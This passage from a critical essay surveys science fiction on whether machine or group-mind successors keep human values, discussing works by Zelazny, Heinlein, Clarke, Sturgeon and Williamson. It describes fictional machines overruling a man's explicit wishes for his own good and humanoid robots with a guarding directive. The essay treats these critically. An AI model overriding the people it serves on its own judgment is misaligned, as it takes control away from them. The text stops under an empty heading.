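Once Frost admits failure, Divcom claims him under the bargain. But Solcom observes that only a man can know fear, and Beta, the machine that runs the southern hemisphere, asks whether anything but a man can know despair. Divcom orders its machines to fetch Frost, but none of them will touch him. Then the Ore-Crusher arrives and begins its story. Frost shouts at it to go away and crush ore, and it puts down the bones and leaves.

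These are strange tests for a quality that Mordel calls immeasurable. The judges have never felt anything, as far as we know, and they decide the case on what Frost says and on whether another machine obeys him. They happen to be right about Frost, but a machine that imitated a man well enough might also have passed.

Once the other machines agree that Frost is a man, they put him back in the human body, though he begs them not to. Divcom sees a problem, because they are disobeying a man's order. The answer is that they must protect a man's life and keep it in his body, whatever he says. Frost asks whether they have no pity. "No," says Mordel, "I only know measurement", and then adds that he also knows duty.

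Overruling Frost turns out well. Six months later he can walk, talk and dress himself, and Solcom and Divcom ask him which of them is the proper ruler of the Earth. He laughs, tells them to stop wrecking each other's work, and gives one the north and the other the south. Both agree at once. Their war, which began before Frost existed, ends when someone appears with the standing to say what their orders were for. They will obey him in almost anything, but they began by overruling him for his own good, and nothing in their directives would stop them from doing it again.

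### Recording a value and having one

Suppose an anthropologist spends years among people who think it disgraceful to eat fish. She learns the rule so well that she can predict which dishes will shock them and which will only embarrass them. Then she flies home and eats fish for lunch. She has an excellent record of the value, perhaps better than any of her hosts could give, but it doesn't motivate her. If she held the value herself, she would feel some reluctance to eat the fish, even if no one was watching or asking her questions.

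A record can serve any purpose. A person who knows exactly what frightens children can use that knowledge to calm or terrify them. Divcom owned the whole library before Frost had read most of it, and used it as bait for Frost.

Frost therefore learned from the books what people had loved, but not why he should love it himself. People now worry about the same gap in language models trained on human writing. He still learned a great deal from the books. He worked out why humans wanted the Earth rebuilt, a question Solcom had never asked, and he learned to say "thank you" to Beta when she apologised for having sent him away. But when asked what he would do if he succeeded, he had no idea and said he would just be a man.

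In Zelazny's account, the records lack experience. This cannot be quite right, because people can have an experience without the values it might be expected to teach, or hold those values without the experience. A torturer may know pain at first hand and inflict it anyway, and a doctor may work all her life to relieve a pain she has never had. I think fear better explains Frost's change. It is an unusual kind of information because nobody can feel it and remain neutral about whether it continues. After five minutes in a body, Frost wanted something for himself, which was never to go through that again, and other wants could presumably grow from there.

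The plot also weakens the link Mordel insisted on between feeling and the body. Once he is back in his metal cube, Frost says that nothing matters. If that is despair, as Beta suggests, then a machine is feeling something Mordel had said no machine could feel. Perhaps a creature needs a body to learn what fear is but can go on feeling it without one.

By this standard AC starts with an advantage over Frost, because it absorbed actual minds, from people who had once had bodies and felt the cold. Some of their motives may have come with them, but the only one Asimov shows in AC's actions after the merger is the determination to answer one question.

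A poem shows the difference between having a record and being moved more clearly than any of Mordel's explanations. One of the first books Frost scanned was A. E. Housman's *A Shropshire Lad*. At the end of the story he recites lines from it to Beta and asks her what comes next. She has the whole library in her memory by this point, and she correctly continues with the lines in which the speaker asks someone to take his hand. Frost had stored the same words for centuries and done nothing with them, but now he tells her that her Pole is cold and that he is lonely.

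### Where Frost's wish came from

Frost wanted to understand Man long before he had a human body, and nobody had told him to. Zelazny offers several hints about the reason, though none explains why the bathtubs interested him. A solar flare disturbed Solcom for thirty-six hours while it was building Frost, and Solcom could never be sure it had made the machine it intended. Frost also has an "unaccountably acute imperative" to work at full capacity, which leaves him looking for things to do. He began exploring the Arctic simply because he wished to.

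The origin of Frost's wish matters because the story is supposed to show a machine that has the records and lacks the values. If he inherited the wish from the people who built Solcom, then he had a human value before he opened a book. That value was curiosity, the trait that Campbell's traveller ordered his machines to build. If the wish came from the flare, the return of humanity depended on chance. In either case, the library could not have brought humanity back without the wish. Solcom, which had the same makers, had no such wish and told Frost that he had no need to know more about Man.

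Being curious about people is very different from caring about them. Frost studied a foetus in a tank and experimented on nervous systems about as coolly as Stapledon's Great Brains experimented on their captives, and he could see no beauty until he had a body, if he saw any then. So the objection shows only that he began with one human motive, and Zelazny's point about the records still holds for fear, loneliness and whatever people felt at a sunset.

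Beta's case suggests a less mysterious source for the curiosity. The story mentions no flare in her history. She asks Frost why he visited Bright Defile, finds that every answer raises another question, and tells him that leaving a problem unfinished disturbs her circuits. An engineer might well build that trait into a machine for practical reasons, without imagining that it would lead to an interest in Housman. But it is still a motive that a maker put there, and it hardly explains why Beta, who has never had a body or felt anything cold, finally says yes when Frost asks whether she would like a pair of hands.

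## Individuality given up: Heinlein's Methuselah's Children and Clarke's Childhood's End

Nobody in "The Last Question" turns down the merger. Fifteen years earlier, Robert Heinlein's *Methuselah's Children* had described people who had a similar opportunity and could refuse it. The story ran in *Astounding* from July to September 1941, and Heinlein rewrote it as a book in 1958. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the world's children join a group mind without anyone asking them or their parents.

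People in both novels stop being separate persons, but Heinlein and Clarke judge this very differently. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hive Minds* lists Heinlein's novel among stories that present a mind able to absorb ordinary humans as something to dread, and Clarke's among those in which a species evolves towards a group mind, a tradition that goes back to Stapledon's cosmic minds.

### Mary Sperling goes over

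Heinlein's travellers are the Howard Families, who live for about two hundred years because a foundation has paid generations of long-lived people to marry one another. Other citizens refuse to believe that breeding explains it and think the Families are hiding a treatment, so the government starts interrogating the Families to get the secret. They escape in a starship and, after a bad experience with another planet's gods, reach the world of the Little People, who share minds with one another. This world has no seasons, and food grows on the trees in whatever flavour the visitors want. The visitors keep putting off their projects.

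Mary Sperling is 183 and looks just over thirty. The Howards stay young for a very long time and then decline quickly. According to the Heinlein Society's *Methuselah's Children* (1997), a Howard dies within ninety days of the diagnosis. Mary cannot stop thinking about this. Lazarus Long, who is older still, suggests that she start another family. She joins the Little People instead, because their shared memory does not end when one of their bodies dies.

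Heinlein refuses mainly because joining does not save the person who joins. Mary wanted to go on living, but only a group with her memories goes on. The Heinlein Society's essay compares the result to a stranger remembering what an old friend remembered, and calls it another form of death. The group has a full record of somebody but no particular stake in it, somewhat like Frost after he read the library.

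Heinlein's conclusion about Mary is easier to accept than what seems to follow from John Locke's view, which gives memory more weight. Locke thought that a person extends as far back as her consciousness of her own past, and on his view a good deal of Mary may be left. But the other Little People now have her memories too, so his view would seem to make every one of them Mary.

The argument works against Mary's motive for joining the Little People, but it would not apply to someone who joined because she was lonely, or because she admired them and thought they should have another member. It also does not show that a group mind cares about nothing worthwhile. The Little People feed a shipload of strangers and seem to wish them well.

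Heinlein gives his travellers two further reasons to leave. The first is that the easy life is making them idle. This is a reason for humans to avoid the planet, but weak evidence that group minds are idle by nature, since the Little People are brilliant biologists and must have worked to become so. The second is that the Little People redesign a baby, Marion Schmidt, in the womb. They evidently mean this as an improvement, but the Families are horrified.

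Jane Davitt, writing in the Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Reader's Discussion Group* (2000), asks why Marion's appearance should stop her from being human, and why readers are relieved when she stays behind. She admits that the relief is not logical, and she seems right. Simak's lopers changed their bodies completely and apparently kept their affections, so an altered body is weak evidence that someone's concerns have changed. Mary's loss is more serious than Marion's, even though Mary's body has not changed at all.

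About ten thousand of the Families, including the Schmidts, decide to stay. The others return to Earth and find that scientists there have discovered how to prolong life while looking for a secret the Families never had. If Mary had waited, she could presumably have had many more years as herself. In *Time Enough for Love* (1973), Lazarus goes back to the Little People's planet after two thousand years and finds no humans and nothing they made. The Heinlein Society's essay takes this as Heinlein's verdict that people could not survive in such a world. But they might also have left nothing behind if they had all joined the Little People.

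Some readers think Heinlein's target was political. David Silver, who ran the discussion group, wonders whether Mary's fate was a comment on Soviet communism. This is possible, but Davitt has read only the later text and says she cannot tell how much hindsight went into it. Even Mary's surname changed from the magazine version, which called her Mary Risling. If Silver is right, the Little People partly stand for a kind of political state, and we can learn less from the novel about minds that really do merge.

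Heinlein also shows a threat to individuality that involves no telepathy. Eleanor Johnson has smothered her son Hubert with attention since he was a baby, and he chooses to stay with the Little People to get away from her. When she decides to stay too, he runs for the ship at the last moment, and she runs after him. In Clarke's novel, the parents cannot keep up with their children, though the children are not trying to escape them.

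### The Overlords' peace

*Childhood's End* opens with American and Soviet engineers racing to launch the first rocket to the Moon. Enormous ships appear over the world's great cities. The visitors, whom people call the Overlords, take control of the Earth through the United Nations with very little force. Their leader, Karellen, hates cruelty and has a passion for justice and order. He also tells people that the stars are not for man.

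Within a couple of generations the Overlords have given people most of what they had ever asked for. There is one world state, crime has almost vanished, and people work only to pay for luxuries. Nearly a quarter of all human activity goes into sport. Hank Greely, who quotes these passages in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi*, also notes that religion is nearly extinct, apart from an austere form of Buddhism, and that science is in decline because it seems futile to spend a lifetime looking for things the Overlords probably discovered long ago. Clarke adds that there are plenty of performers but no great new works of art.

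The decline of science is odd because people still enjoy chess, which Clarke counts among their sports, even though an Overlord could presumably beat them. Perhaps the difference is that a chess player wants a good game, whereas a scientist wants to find something nobody knows. That becomes impossible once anyone knows it, even someone on another planet who will not share it. People in the Golden Age may be as curious as ever and have lost only the hope of being first. This would make them better off than the last people in *Twilight*, who had very nearly stopped wondering about anything.

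In an essay also titled *Childhood's End*, Samuelson (1973) attributes the general mood of mild anxiety, resentment and lethargy to two causes, the absence of real suffering and a sense of inferiority. Clarke supports the second by comparing humanity to a cultured Indian under the British Raj, who could see the benefits of foreign rule and still feel what it was doing to his own people. The first is more doubtful. The claim that people need suffering to paint well would be a strange defence of suffering, and Clarke never tests the two causes separately, because the Overlords bring both comfort and humiliation on the same day.

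Some people try to recover what they have lost. Živković's *Utopia in Childhood's End by Arthur C. Clarke* begins with a passage in which Clarke writes that no utopia can satisfy everyone all the time. The dissatisfied establish New Athens, an island colony for artists, where they live more simply and try to create something worthwhile. George and Jean Greggson move there with their children, and Jean wonders how she will manage in a kitchen after a lifetime of ordering dinner from a central service. Samuelson notes that the colonists do not think their work has any real value. The Overlords are interested in the island because it is a convenient place to watch gifted children.

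### What the children inherit

The Greggsons' son Jeff begins to dream of other planets. His baby sister changes too, and then children everywhere do. Karellen compares the process to crystals forming around a first nucleus in a solution. He finally explains that the Overlords came to protect a transformation they cannot undergo themselves. They serve the Overmind, which he believes is the sum of many races and is trying to extend its powers and its awareness of the universe.

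George asks Rashaverak, another Overlord, what he and Jean should do about the children. Rashaverak gently tells him to enjoy them while he can, because "They will not be yours for long." Greely remarks that this would be good advice to any parent. But ordinary children who leave home can still write or visit, while Jeff lies dreaming and his dog mourns for him. The children soon withdraw from adults completely, and the Overlords clear a continent to keep them on.

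The children in *Childhood's End* descend from humans but don't share human concerns. They are born to human parents and grow up in human families, so Clarke keeps what people most often rely on to pass on their values, shared blood and a few years of upbringing. The children do inherit the power to join the Overmind, which was already latent in human minds. But people can inherit an ability without the interests that accompanied it, as a general may owe his gift for command to a grandmother who ran a school without sharing her interest in teaching.

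The adults lose their future as well as their children. New Athens was founded to keep human culture alive, and now there is no one to inherit it. The colonists blow up the island and themselves with it. Some of what they valued did not depend on having descendants, and George and Jean still have each other's company when they die together. But teaching, planting orchards and founding colonies all depend partly on people who come afterwards, and the children, who are humanity's only successors, have no interest in what the adults leave behind.

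Karellen told the survivors that it might be kindest to destroy them, as one would a fatally injured pet, but that he could not do it. He hoped that humanity would go to its rest knowing it had not lived in vain. Whether this should console them depends on what humanity's purpose was. If it was to supply the Overmind with another race, humanity succeeded, but George and Jean had never heard of that purpose until the Overmind took their children.

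The only man who sees the rest is Jan Rodricks, who had stowed away on an Overlord ship because he could not bear being told to stay on Earth. Time passes more slowly on a ship near the speed of light, so he returns after every other adult is dead. By then the children have killed all other life around them, down to the plants, because "the presence of other minds disturbed them". The Overlords can no longer safely go near the children, so Karellen asks Jan to go down and describe what happens. He reports while the children turn the Earth into energy for their journey, and he dies with the planet.

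Jan is a better judge than most witnesses in these stories. He has not merged with anyone, so he is not vouching for himself, and he gains nothing by flattering the children. He describes an end that "repudiated optimism and pessimism alike", in a line quoted on a New York University teaching page, *Childhood's End* (2016). However, he can report only what the children do, not what it is like to be one of them. They use their ancestors' planet as fuel, and he does not mention any regret among them.

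### Karellen and the children

In his last message, Jan says goodbye to Karellen and Rashaverak and tells them, with good reason, that he is sorry for them. Goldman, in *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord*, points out that the Overlords have kept their individuality and still have a use for the word "I", whereas the children have lost every trace of humanity. The Overlords reason, do research, feel envy and try to comfort people who are about to lose everything. They resolve to serve, without despair, a master they cannot understand and have no hope of joining. Samuelson, who is much harder on the novel, calls Karellen "the most human of all", and Greely finds him its saddest character.

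If the Overlords in *Childhood's End* had settled on the empty Earth, more human values would have survived than did after the children left. But the Overlords did not learn those values from humans. They were already curious and capable of pity when they arrived. It is lucky for the humans who deal with them that the two species share some values, but this does not show how humanity could get an heir that shares them.

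The Overlords' faults make them less admirable than their manners suggest, though no less like us. Karellen misleads people for decades about why he came, manages humanity's disappearance, and probably let Jan stow away so that he would have a witness. He complains that people treat him as a dictator when he is only a civil servant carrying out a colonial policy he did not design, an excuse many human officials have used. On their home planet, the Overlords are so eager to study Jan that they forget he needs sleep.

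Readers also spend far more time with Karellen than with the children. We hear Karellen's jokes and follow his thoughts as he looks back at the ruined solar system, but Clarke never takes us inside the mind the children share, which may contain concerns as rich as any of ours. Still, the evidence we have counts against the children. They killed everything within reach because it bothered them, whereas Karellen did not kill the last adults, though he could have done so as an act of mercy.

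Heinlein's test gives the same result more quickly. Mary at least decided for herself, though partly out of fear, and she lost only her own separate life. Jeff was a small boy who had bad dreams, and he didn't choose what happened to him. The Overmind will grow by absorbing him, but nobody can say whether he would have wanted that.

### A paradox and its resolution

Critics have long disagreed about whether this ending is a triumph. Samuelson finds in the Overmind "unlimited power used for unknowable purposes". He also traces Clarke's religious imagery through the book. The Overmind resembles God or the Oversoul, the children's change recalls Nirvana and the Last Judgment, and the Overlords, who believe in reason, look exactly like devils, with horns, leathery wings and barbed tails. Samuelson thinks these associations encourage readers to treat something inevitable as somehow good.

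This is a powerful objection, because very little else in the novel suggests that the Overmind is good. Karellen thinks it wants to grow, but he admits that this is only a theory, and growth wouldn't show goodness anyway, since cities, companies and tumours can also grow. If Clarke had left out the imagery and simply described a vast unknown being absorbing one species after another through their children, most readers would have taken it for a horror story.

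Goldman reads the imagery the opposite way, arguing that Clarke makes the Overlords look like Satan so that readers will ask whether they have been wrong about evil. Readers who learn to trust Karellen, in his view, should also stop assuming that whatever resembles heaven is good. Clarke may have intended this, but the Overmind still has nothing in its favour except its size and glory.

Huntington (1974), in *The Unity of Childhood's End*, gives the most careful defence of the ending. He argues that Clarke believed in two stages of progress. In the first, people advance by reason and technology. In the second, a higher being lifts them to another level of existence. The second stage "obliterates" the first rather than building on it, as the adult in St Paul's letter puts away childish things. The two levels cannot communicate. Huntington contrasts this with Plato's philosopher, who leaves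 the cave, sees the sun, and has a duty to go back and tell the others.

Yet Huntington also says that the destruction of the Earth represents a continuation of the human spirit. He acknowledges the difficulty with this and sets it out as a proportion: humans are to Overlords as Overlords are to the Overmind. If, for illustration, humans are at 1 and Overlords at 10, the Overmind must be at 100. But the ending treats humanity and the Overmind as the same in spirit, which puts 1 level with 100. The proportion would allow this only if the Overlords were on that level too, and the whole plot depends on the Overlords being on a different one.

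Huntington concludes that Clarke "is having it two ways" logically but succeeds artistically. The Overlords, who are masters of one species and servants of another being, link the two halves of the book. Images of destruction accompany progress throughout, so the end of the Earth feels both terrible and fitting. Jan's presence helps readers judge how much is lost in the change. Huntington thinks Clarke never managed this so well elsewhere, and he compares the paradox to those that myths and dreams allow people to accept.

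All of this could be true without any human value having survived. A good funeral can reconcile a family to a death by making it seem part of an order that includes them, even though the person has not survived. In the same way, a well-made ending may help readers feel grief and exhilaration at once without showing that both feelings are justified. Huntington says that he is judging the novel's pattern and leaving aside its ideology, and that whether destruction and progress are in fact connected is a different matter.

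To answer whether human values survive in the children of *Childhood's End*, Clarke would have had to show them caring about something that people cared about. One of them might have spared an animal or looked for a mother. The closest scene is the one in which Jeff's dog waits for him, but only the dog shows any attachment.

Huntington's claim may hold if "the human spirit" means a drive to go further, which the children certainly have. He writes elsewhere in the essay that the Overmind saves the human energy that leads to progress, which would have gone to waste in a comfortable utopia. This idea of the spirit is close to the narrow idea of the human that Connolly finds throughout the genre. It leaves out George's affection for his family, the colonists' wish to make something good, and Jan's pity for the Overlords. A reader who thinks those were the better part of us has no reason to take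 comfort in the survival of the energy alone.

St Paul's comparison is also weaker than it looks. A grown woman who has put away her dolls can usually remember why she loved them and explain the change to a child, at least roughly. She may also still love the father who gave them to her. But as far as Jan can tell, the children in the novel abandon both the toys and the father, and no one can ask them why afterwards. Other writers imagined group minds whose members stay distinct, so joining minds does not have to cause this loss.

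### The disclaimer

Clarke put an unusual notice at the front of the paperback: "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." Goldman reports that Clarke explained it in a letter to the critic Thomas Clareson, saying he wanted readers to know that he still believed in the future he had described in his non-fiction, above all in *Exploration of Space*. The notice could also be read as a verdict on the Overmind, and Samuelson suggests that Clarke may have been uneasy about making readers choose between cold reason and a mystical surrender of the self.

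On this account, the opinion Clarke was disowning was chiefly Karellen's ruling about the stars. He had spent years arguing that people should travel into space, and he had now written a popular novel in which they are forbidden to. The notice therefore gives little help to either side in the dispute over the children, though it does make it harder to treat the novel as a recommendation. *Exploration of Space* also describes the end of the childhood of our race, but dates it to the first landings on Mars and Venus. The narrator of that passage is looking back a thousand years later and still says "us".

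## Group minds given a human conscience: Sturgeon's More Than Human and The Cosmic Rape

The American writer Theodore Sturgeon published *More Than Human* in 1953, the same year as Clarke's *Childhood's End*, and both novels end with people joining a larger mind. Clarke's children stop caring about anyone when they enter the Overmind, whereas Sturgeon's group mind cares about almost nobody until an ordinary man persuades it to change. Sturgeon treated a conscience as a separate part that a successor to humanity might lack. In *The Cosmic Rape*, five years later, he joined all of humanity to an alien mind, and the union improves the alien.

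### How the gestalt forms

Sturgeon calls his new creature *Homo gestalt*, after the German word psychologists use for a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. It begins with Lone, who lives rough, cannot speak and hardly thinks, though he has an undeveloped gift for sensing other minds. A farming couple, the Prodds, nurse him after a beating, and he learns to talk. When they expect a child of their own, he moves out and builds a hut in the woods. Janie, who can move objects by thought, finds him there, along with twins who can teleport. Later he takes in the Prodds' baby, who looks like a child with Down's syndrome and has a mind that works like a computer. Only Janie can talk to the baby.

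Lone asks Baby what they all are, and Baby answers that they are one creature. Lone is delighted and says they will grow. Baby doubts it, because the creature can do practically anything but has an idiot for a head. Baby is right for some years. Their greatest invention is an antigravity device, which Lone fits to Prodd's old truck.

After Lone dies, Gerry, a boy who ran away from an orphanage where he had met only hatred, becomes the head. He takes the others to live with Alicia Kew, a rich recluse who owed Lone a favour. She mothers them, tries to send Baby away, and makes life so easy that they begin to lose the ability to work as one. Gerry kills her. In the middle part of the novel, he visits a psychiatrist, Stern, to find out why he did it. He recovers a buried memory and with it the power to read and alter minds, which he uses to wipe the session from Stern's memory. Stern had warned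 him that without morality the creature would be as lonely as Lone once was. *Graham Sleight's Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes that this part ends with Gerry asking, "What the hell is morality, anyway?"

By now nobody can restrain Gerry. He can change what outsiders remember. Janie hates what he does, but Shmoop's *More Than Human Part 3, Section 14 Summary* explains that she cannot attack him without attacking herself, since they are one life form. Gerry uses his power to pursue grudges. Hip Barrows, a gifted young engineer in the army, noticed shells behaving oddly over a firing range and traced the trouble to Prodd's truck, which was buried there. Gerry, posing as an Air Force psychiatrist, wrecked Hip's mind. When Hip tracked him down years later, Gerry ordered him to fall ill and die. Janie gets Hip out of jail, nurses him until he remembers all this, and takes him to Gerry, hoping that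 seeing him will make Gerry ashamed.

### Hip's argument

While Janie goes in first, Hip waits in a side room and tries to work out what rules could apply to a creature with no equals. He suspects that morals are a coded survival instinct, and he notices that they differ between societies. He settles on two definitions, quoted in Shmoop's *More Than Human Morality and Ethics Quotes*. Morals are "Society's code for individual survival", and ethics are "An individual's code for society's survival".

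Hardly anyone uses the words this way. A woman who leaves her neighbours' hens alone, as her village taught her to, is following a moral rule in Hip's sense, and keeping it lets her live there safely. If she also refuses to divert the stream through her garden because the village would not last long without water, she is following an ethical code in his sense. No rule forbids diverting the stream, and she could have thought of the code by herself.

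As far as Hip knows, Gerry is the only one of his kind. He has no society of gestalts to teach him rules or protect him in return for following them, so morality is no use to him. But one person can hold an ethic alone, as a castaway can keep a spring clean for whoever lands next.

Hip still has to work out which society Gerry should preserve. He wavers ("He has no society; yet he has") and decides that Gerry belongs with humanity, because Gerry came from it and may give rise to whatever follows. The code, which Hip calls an ethos, is therefore "a reverence for your sources and your posterity", which in practice means that Gerry should help humanity.

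Gerry comes to blindfolded, with Hip's knife at his throat. Hip tells him that killing a monster would be a moral act. Then Hip removes the blindfold, putting himself entirely in Gerry's power, and invites Gerry to read his mind. Gerry does, and says that he is ashamed, for the first time in his life. Hip offers to leave because he doesn't want to live beside something he can't be part of. Janie tells him that the creature is missing a piece, its conscience, and that he is that piece.

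### Why Gerry listens

Hip has shown that a solitary creature could have an ethics, but not why it would want one. Shmoop points out that the reasoning is circular. If Gerry's obligations come from a code, his obligation to adopt that code has to come from something else. Hip answers that the ethos "requires belief rather than obedience", which is honest but leaves Gerry free to ignore it.

Reverence for one's sources is also an odd thing to ask of Gerry, whose sources abandoned him to an orphanage. Hip seems to want him to admire the whole line of his ancestors rather than thank its latest members, since he traces it back to the first wild creature whose "heart leapt when he saw a star". Wonder is again what makes the ancestor admirable. But people can admire their ancestors without helping them, so "help humanity" is a separate demand that Hip has added to the reverence. A visitor to a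 museum may be deeply moved by the skull of an early human and feel no duty towards its owner. That does no harm when the owner is long dead, but Gerry's sources are alive, and he has been killing some of them.

Sleight rightly calls Hip's message effective and affecting "rhetoric", because the argument itself probably affects Gerry less than everything around it. According to Shmoop, the message opens by telling Gerry that both of them were hated boys who wanted to be needed and who turned into monsters. Gerry can read minds, so he knows that Hip means it. Hip has also just given up the only advantage he had. Gerry is wretched and as lonely as Stern said he would become, so it would be surprising if he felt nothing on learning, from someone he has injured as badly as he could, that he might still be of use to people.

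Sturgeon relies on Gerry being human enough to respond to Hip's argument. Gerry did not know what he owed anybody, but he already wanted to belong somewhere, and a person who wants that can be shamed. The first of Stapledon's Great Brains, who felt neither tenderness nor gratitude, would presumably have read Hip's mind without shame and continued his experiments. Sturgeon might reply that *Homo gestalt* consists of human beings, and Janie does tell Hip that its parts are not very different from him. That is a fair defence of the plot, but it means Hip's argument would have little effect on a successor that was not made of human beings.

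The order of events also makes it hard to see Hip as the missing part. Gerry is ashamed before Hip joins, so the creature has begun to grow a conscience without him. Janie says his task will be to turn the ethic into a consistent morality. He could help with that by reminding the creature of what it had resolved, but Sturgeon gives no sign that Hip could stop Gerry if the shame wore off. Padlipsky (2003), in *Of Sturgeon and Other Fish, Some "Close Readings"*, describes him as the gestalt's "small still voice", but Gerry had ignored Janie's voice for years. Once Hip joins, he is in the same position as Janie, because fighting Gerry would mean fighting himself.

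### The gestalts who were watching

As soon as Gerry has changed, he hears the voices of older gestalts, each with its own personality, who have been waiting for him to be complete. In the conversation summarized in Shmoop's *More Than Human Part 3, Section 21 Summary*, Gerry thinks they have been punishing him, and they reply that they only kept him in quarantine. They say that multiplicity is their first characteristic and unity their second, and that they are part of humanity. For centuries they have nudged its artists and inventors, and one of them once whistled a phrase to Haydn. SF Encyclopedia's *Sturgeon, Theodore* classes them as secret masters, a label they would reject, since they decline credit for what people have achieved. Gerry concludes that Hip's ethic was too small and humbly joins them.

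This means Hip was wrong to think Gerry was alone of his kind. Gerry had a society all along, with a strict rule about admission, and morality in Hip's sense did apply to him. But it was useful that neither man knew. If Gerry had known that powerful strangers were judging him, he might have behaved well only out of fear, like Simak's weasel, which spares other animals because it is afraid of the Dogs. He changed when he believed nobody could reward him for it, so the older gestalts have good reason to think the change was sincere.

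The arrangement is a terrible safeguard for anyone else. The quarantine kept Gerry away from other gestalts but left him free among human beings. He killed Alicia Kew and other people, and he took years of Hip's life, while immortals who could have intervened waited for him to mature. They tell Gerry that a nuclear war would be a short moment in the whole of history, and Shmoop's *What's Up With the Ending?* reports that they will let thousands die if millions might live as a result. Their calculation may be correct, but the thousands have no way to question it or even to learn that anyone made it.

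Nobody checks the older gestalts in turn. We hear that their shared faith makes them incorruptible while Gerry is weeping with worship, a feeling he identifies as self-respect. SciFi Mind's admiring review, *More Than Human by Theodore Sturgeon*, describes this resolution as less convincing than the rest of the book. It is at least very convenient, because Hip's ethos had left everything to Gerry's good will, and Sturgeon supplies wise guardians a few pages later.

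### A code that later beings may replace

Hip doesn't expect his ethos to last for ever. He tells Gerry that when there are enough gestalts, "your ethics will be their morals". When those morals stop suiting them, a later being will make new ones, while still revering Gerry and those who came before him. Gerry's heirs may therefore drop any rule, provided they honour the people who handed it down.

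Hip's full name is Hippocrates, and doctors have treated the Hippocratic oath in much this way. The ancient oath calls on Apollo and forbids cutting for the stone. Most doctors no longer swear by any gods, and surgeons routinely remove stones. Yet students who take a modern version feel they are joining an old tradition, and the ancient text asks the new doctor to honour his teacher like a parent.

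Hip's heirs would be better off than the ones in del Rey's and Simak's stories, because he wants them to be free to revise their ideals and also to remember who came before them. Jorgen's robots could revise their ideals but could not honour makers they had never heard of. The Dogs honour a half-remembered Man, but Jenkins keeps from them the knowledge they would need to reconsider what he taught. Some people who now propose handing moral decisions to AI systems that can reflect on them want those systems to have both the freedom and the memory.

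But the memory may not restrain the freedom very much. Hip says that the new morals should suit the new species, and such morals may not suit us. Each generation could sincerely revere its parents, give up one human concern and pass on the rest, until a later generation revered its ancestors but kept none of their concerns. Doctors are protected against this because their patients complain, but Gerry's successors would have no such protection. Reverence would protect more if it required each generation to find out why earlier people had held a value before dropping it, though Hip, who has only a few minutes to talk, doesn't mention this.

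### The Medusa mends humanity

*The Cosmic Rape* appeared in August 1958, the same month as a shorter magazine version, "To Marry Medusa". The Medusa is a group mind that has absorbed two galaxies and is absorbing a third. One of its spores reaches Earth in a half-eaten hamburger. Dan Gurlick, a homeless alcoholic who hates everyone, eats the hamburger out of a dustbin.

Every intelligent species the Medusa has met thinks as a group, so it can't understand how separate people have achieved so much. It decides that humanity must be a group mind that has broken apart. Freaky Trigger (2009) says the Medusa believes people split apart to defend themselves when they first met it, whereas Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* says it believes they separated over time. The Medusa must reunite human minds before taking them over. It sets Gurlick to find out how to "put people's brains back together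 again", and he steals money to buy materials for the machines that will do it.

The machines work, and everyone on Earth can suddenly share everyone else's thoughts. The Medusa had meant to control the result, but SF Encyclopedia describes the change as being to the invader's own "ultimate betterment", and humanity ends up in communion with the inhabitants of all those galaxies. Presumably the Medusa gains minds that had learned to think alone, which it had never met before. It was wrong to think that something had broken in human history, but Sturgeon agrees with it that people were unwell.

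It is harder to tell how far anyone remains a separate person. P2P Foundation's *To Marry Medusa* quotes a reader, Paul Fernhout, who thinks the human side is a network of individual people, in contrast to the Medusa's single unity. Some of the plot supports him. Fantasy Literature's *The Cosmic Rape by Theodore Sturgeon* criticizes a scene after the union in which three young women escape from Gurlick, run for help and come back talking to their rescuer, when they could have called him by thought. The reviewer treats this as a slip, but it may also mean that joined people keep their own voices and some of their old habits.

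Sturgeon's language suggests the opposite. In a passage that Fantasy Literature quotes, he describes mankind as one patient with one body, now rid of a diseased organ that he calls its "cessgland". A reader commenting at Science Fiction Ruminations was shaken by the death of Henry, a frightened five-year-old who "wanted very much to live", but also thought it necessary. If Henry was only a cell that the body needed to lose, his death did the body no harm, but if he was still a distinct person, no benefit to the whole would cancel the loss.

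### Whether understanding is enough

Bormgans (2025) objects that Sturgeon misunderstands cooperation in *The Cosmic Rape*. The Medusa stands for the group and humans for the individual, but humans are among the most cooperative animals. They hunted mammoths and launched Apollo 11 together, and even the theory of relativity took help from other people. The Medusa's comparison of itself to a hive also fails, because bees aren't telepathic and have to communicate, much as we do. Sturgeon could answer that the mistake is the Medusa's. But he also presents telepathic union as the cure for what is wrong with us, and Bormgans's examples show that people have cooperated a great deal without it.

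Bormgans agrees with Sturgeon, though, that much hatred and mistrust would vanish if we knew one another's thoughts in full. This concedes too much, because only some of the characters suffer from missing information. Henry can't tell kindness from punishment, because his father smiles before hurting him. Four-year-old Sharon Brevix gets lost when her parents drive off without her by mistake, and a joined humanity would know at once where to look. But Paul Sanders is about to drug and rape a woman from his office, and he needs the drug because he already knows she doesn't want him.

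Sturgeon seems to have seen this, because his union not only informs people but also removes the cessgland, which had been turning "Achievement ('I have built') into Position ('I have power')". People therefore lose some of their motives. Most readers will be glad to see those motives go, but many human beings have cared a great deal about power and position. Hip left Gerry free to refuse, whereas nobody asked the people of 1958 first, and by the time they approve of the change, it has already altered their minds.

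Gurlick is the only person in the book who looks at what the others have and turns it down. He has seen distant worlds through the Medusa, but at the end he apparently prefers to go on hating everybody. The reviewer at Fantasy Literature finds it hard to believe that anyone would choose this. Given Gurlick's character, his refusal is a weak argument against the union.

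## Rules kept and their purpose lost: Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and Asimov's robots of 1974

Sturgeon's Hip Barrows could only ask Gerry to adopt an ethic. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, describes an engineer who, rather than rely on persuasion, builds what he believes is the right rule into humanity's successors from the start and makes sure nobody can remove it. The story appeared less than two years after Hiroshima, and Williamson was worried that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run.

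Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one day, he finds a new shop with a small, graceful black robot in the window and a sign that promises "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The robots call themselves humanoids, and the words on the sign are their Prime Directive. One great brain on the planet Wing IV controls all of them. They charge no money but ask people to sign over their property in return for total service. Underhill refuses, but his wife Aurora accepts a free trial, and his business soon collapses.

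### From the directive to the door knobs

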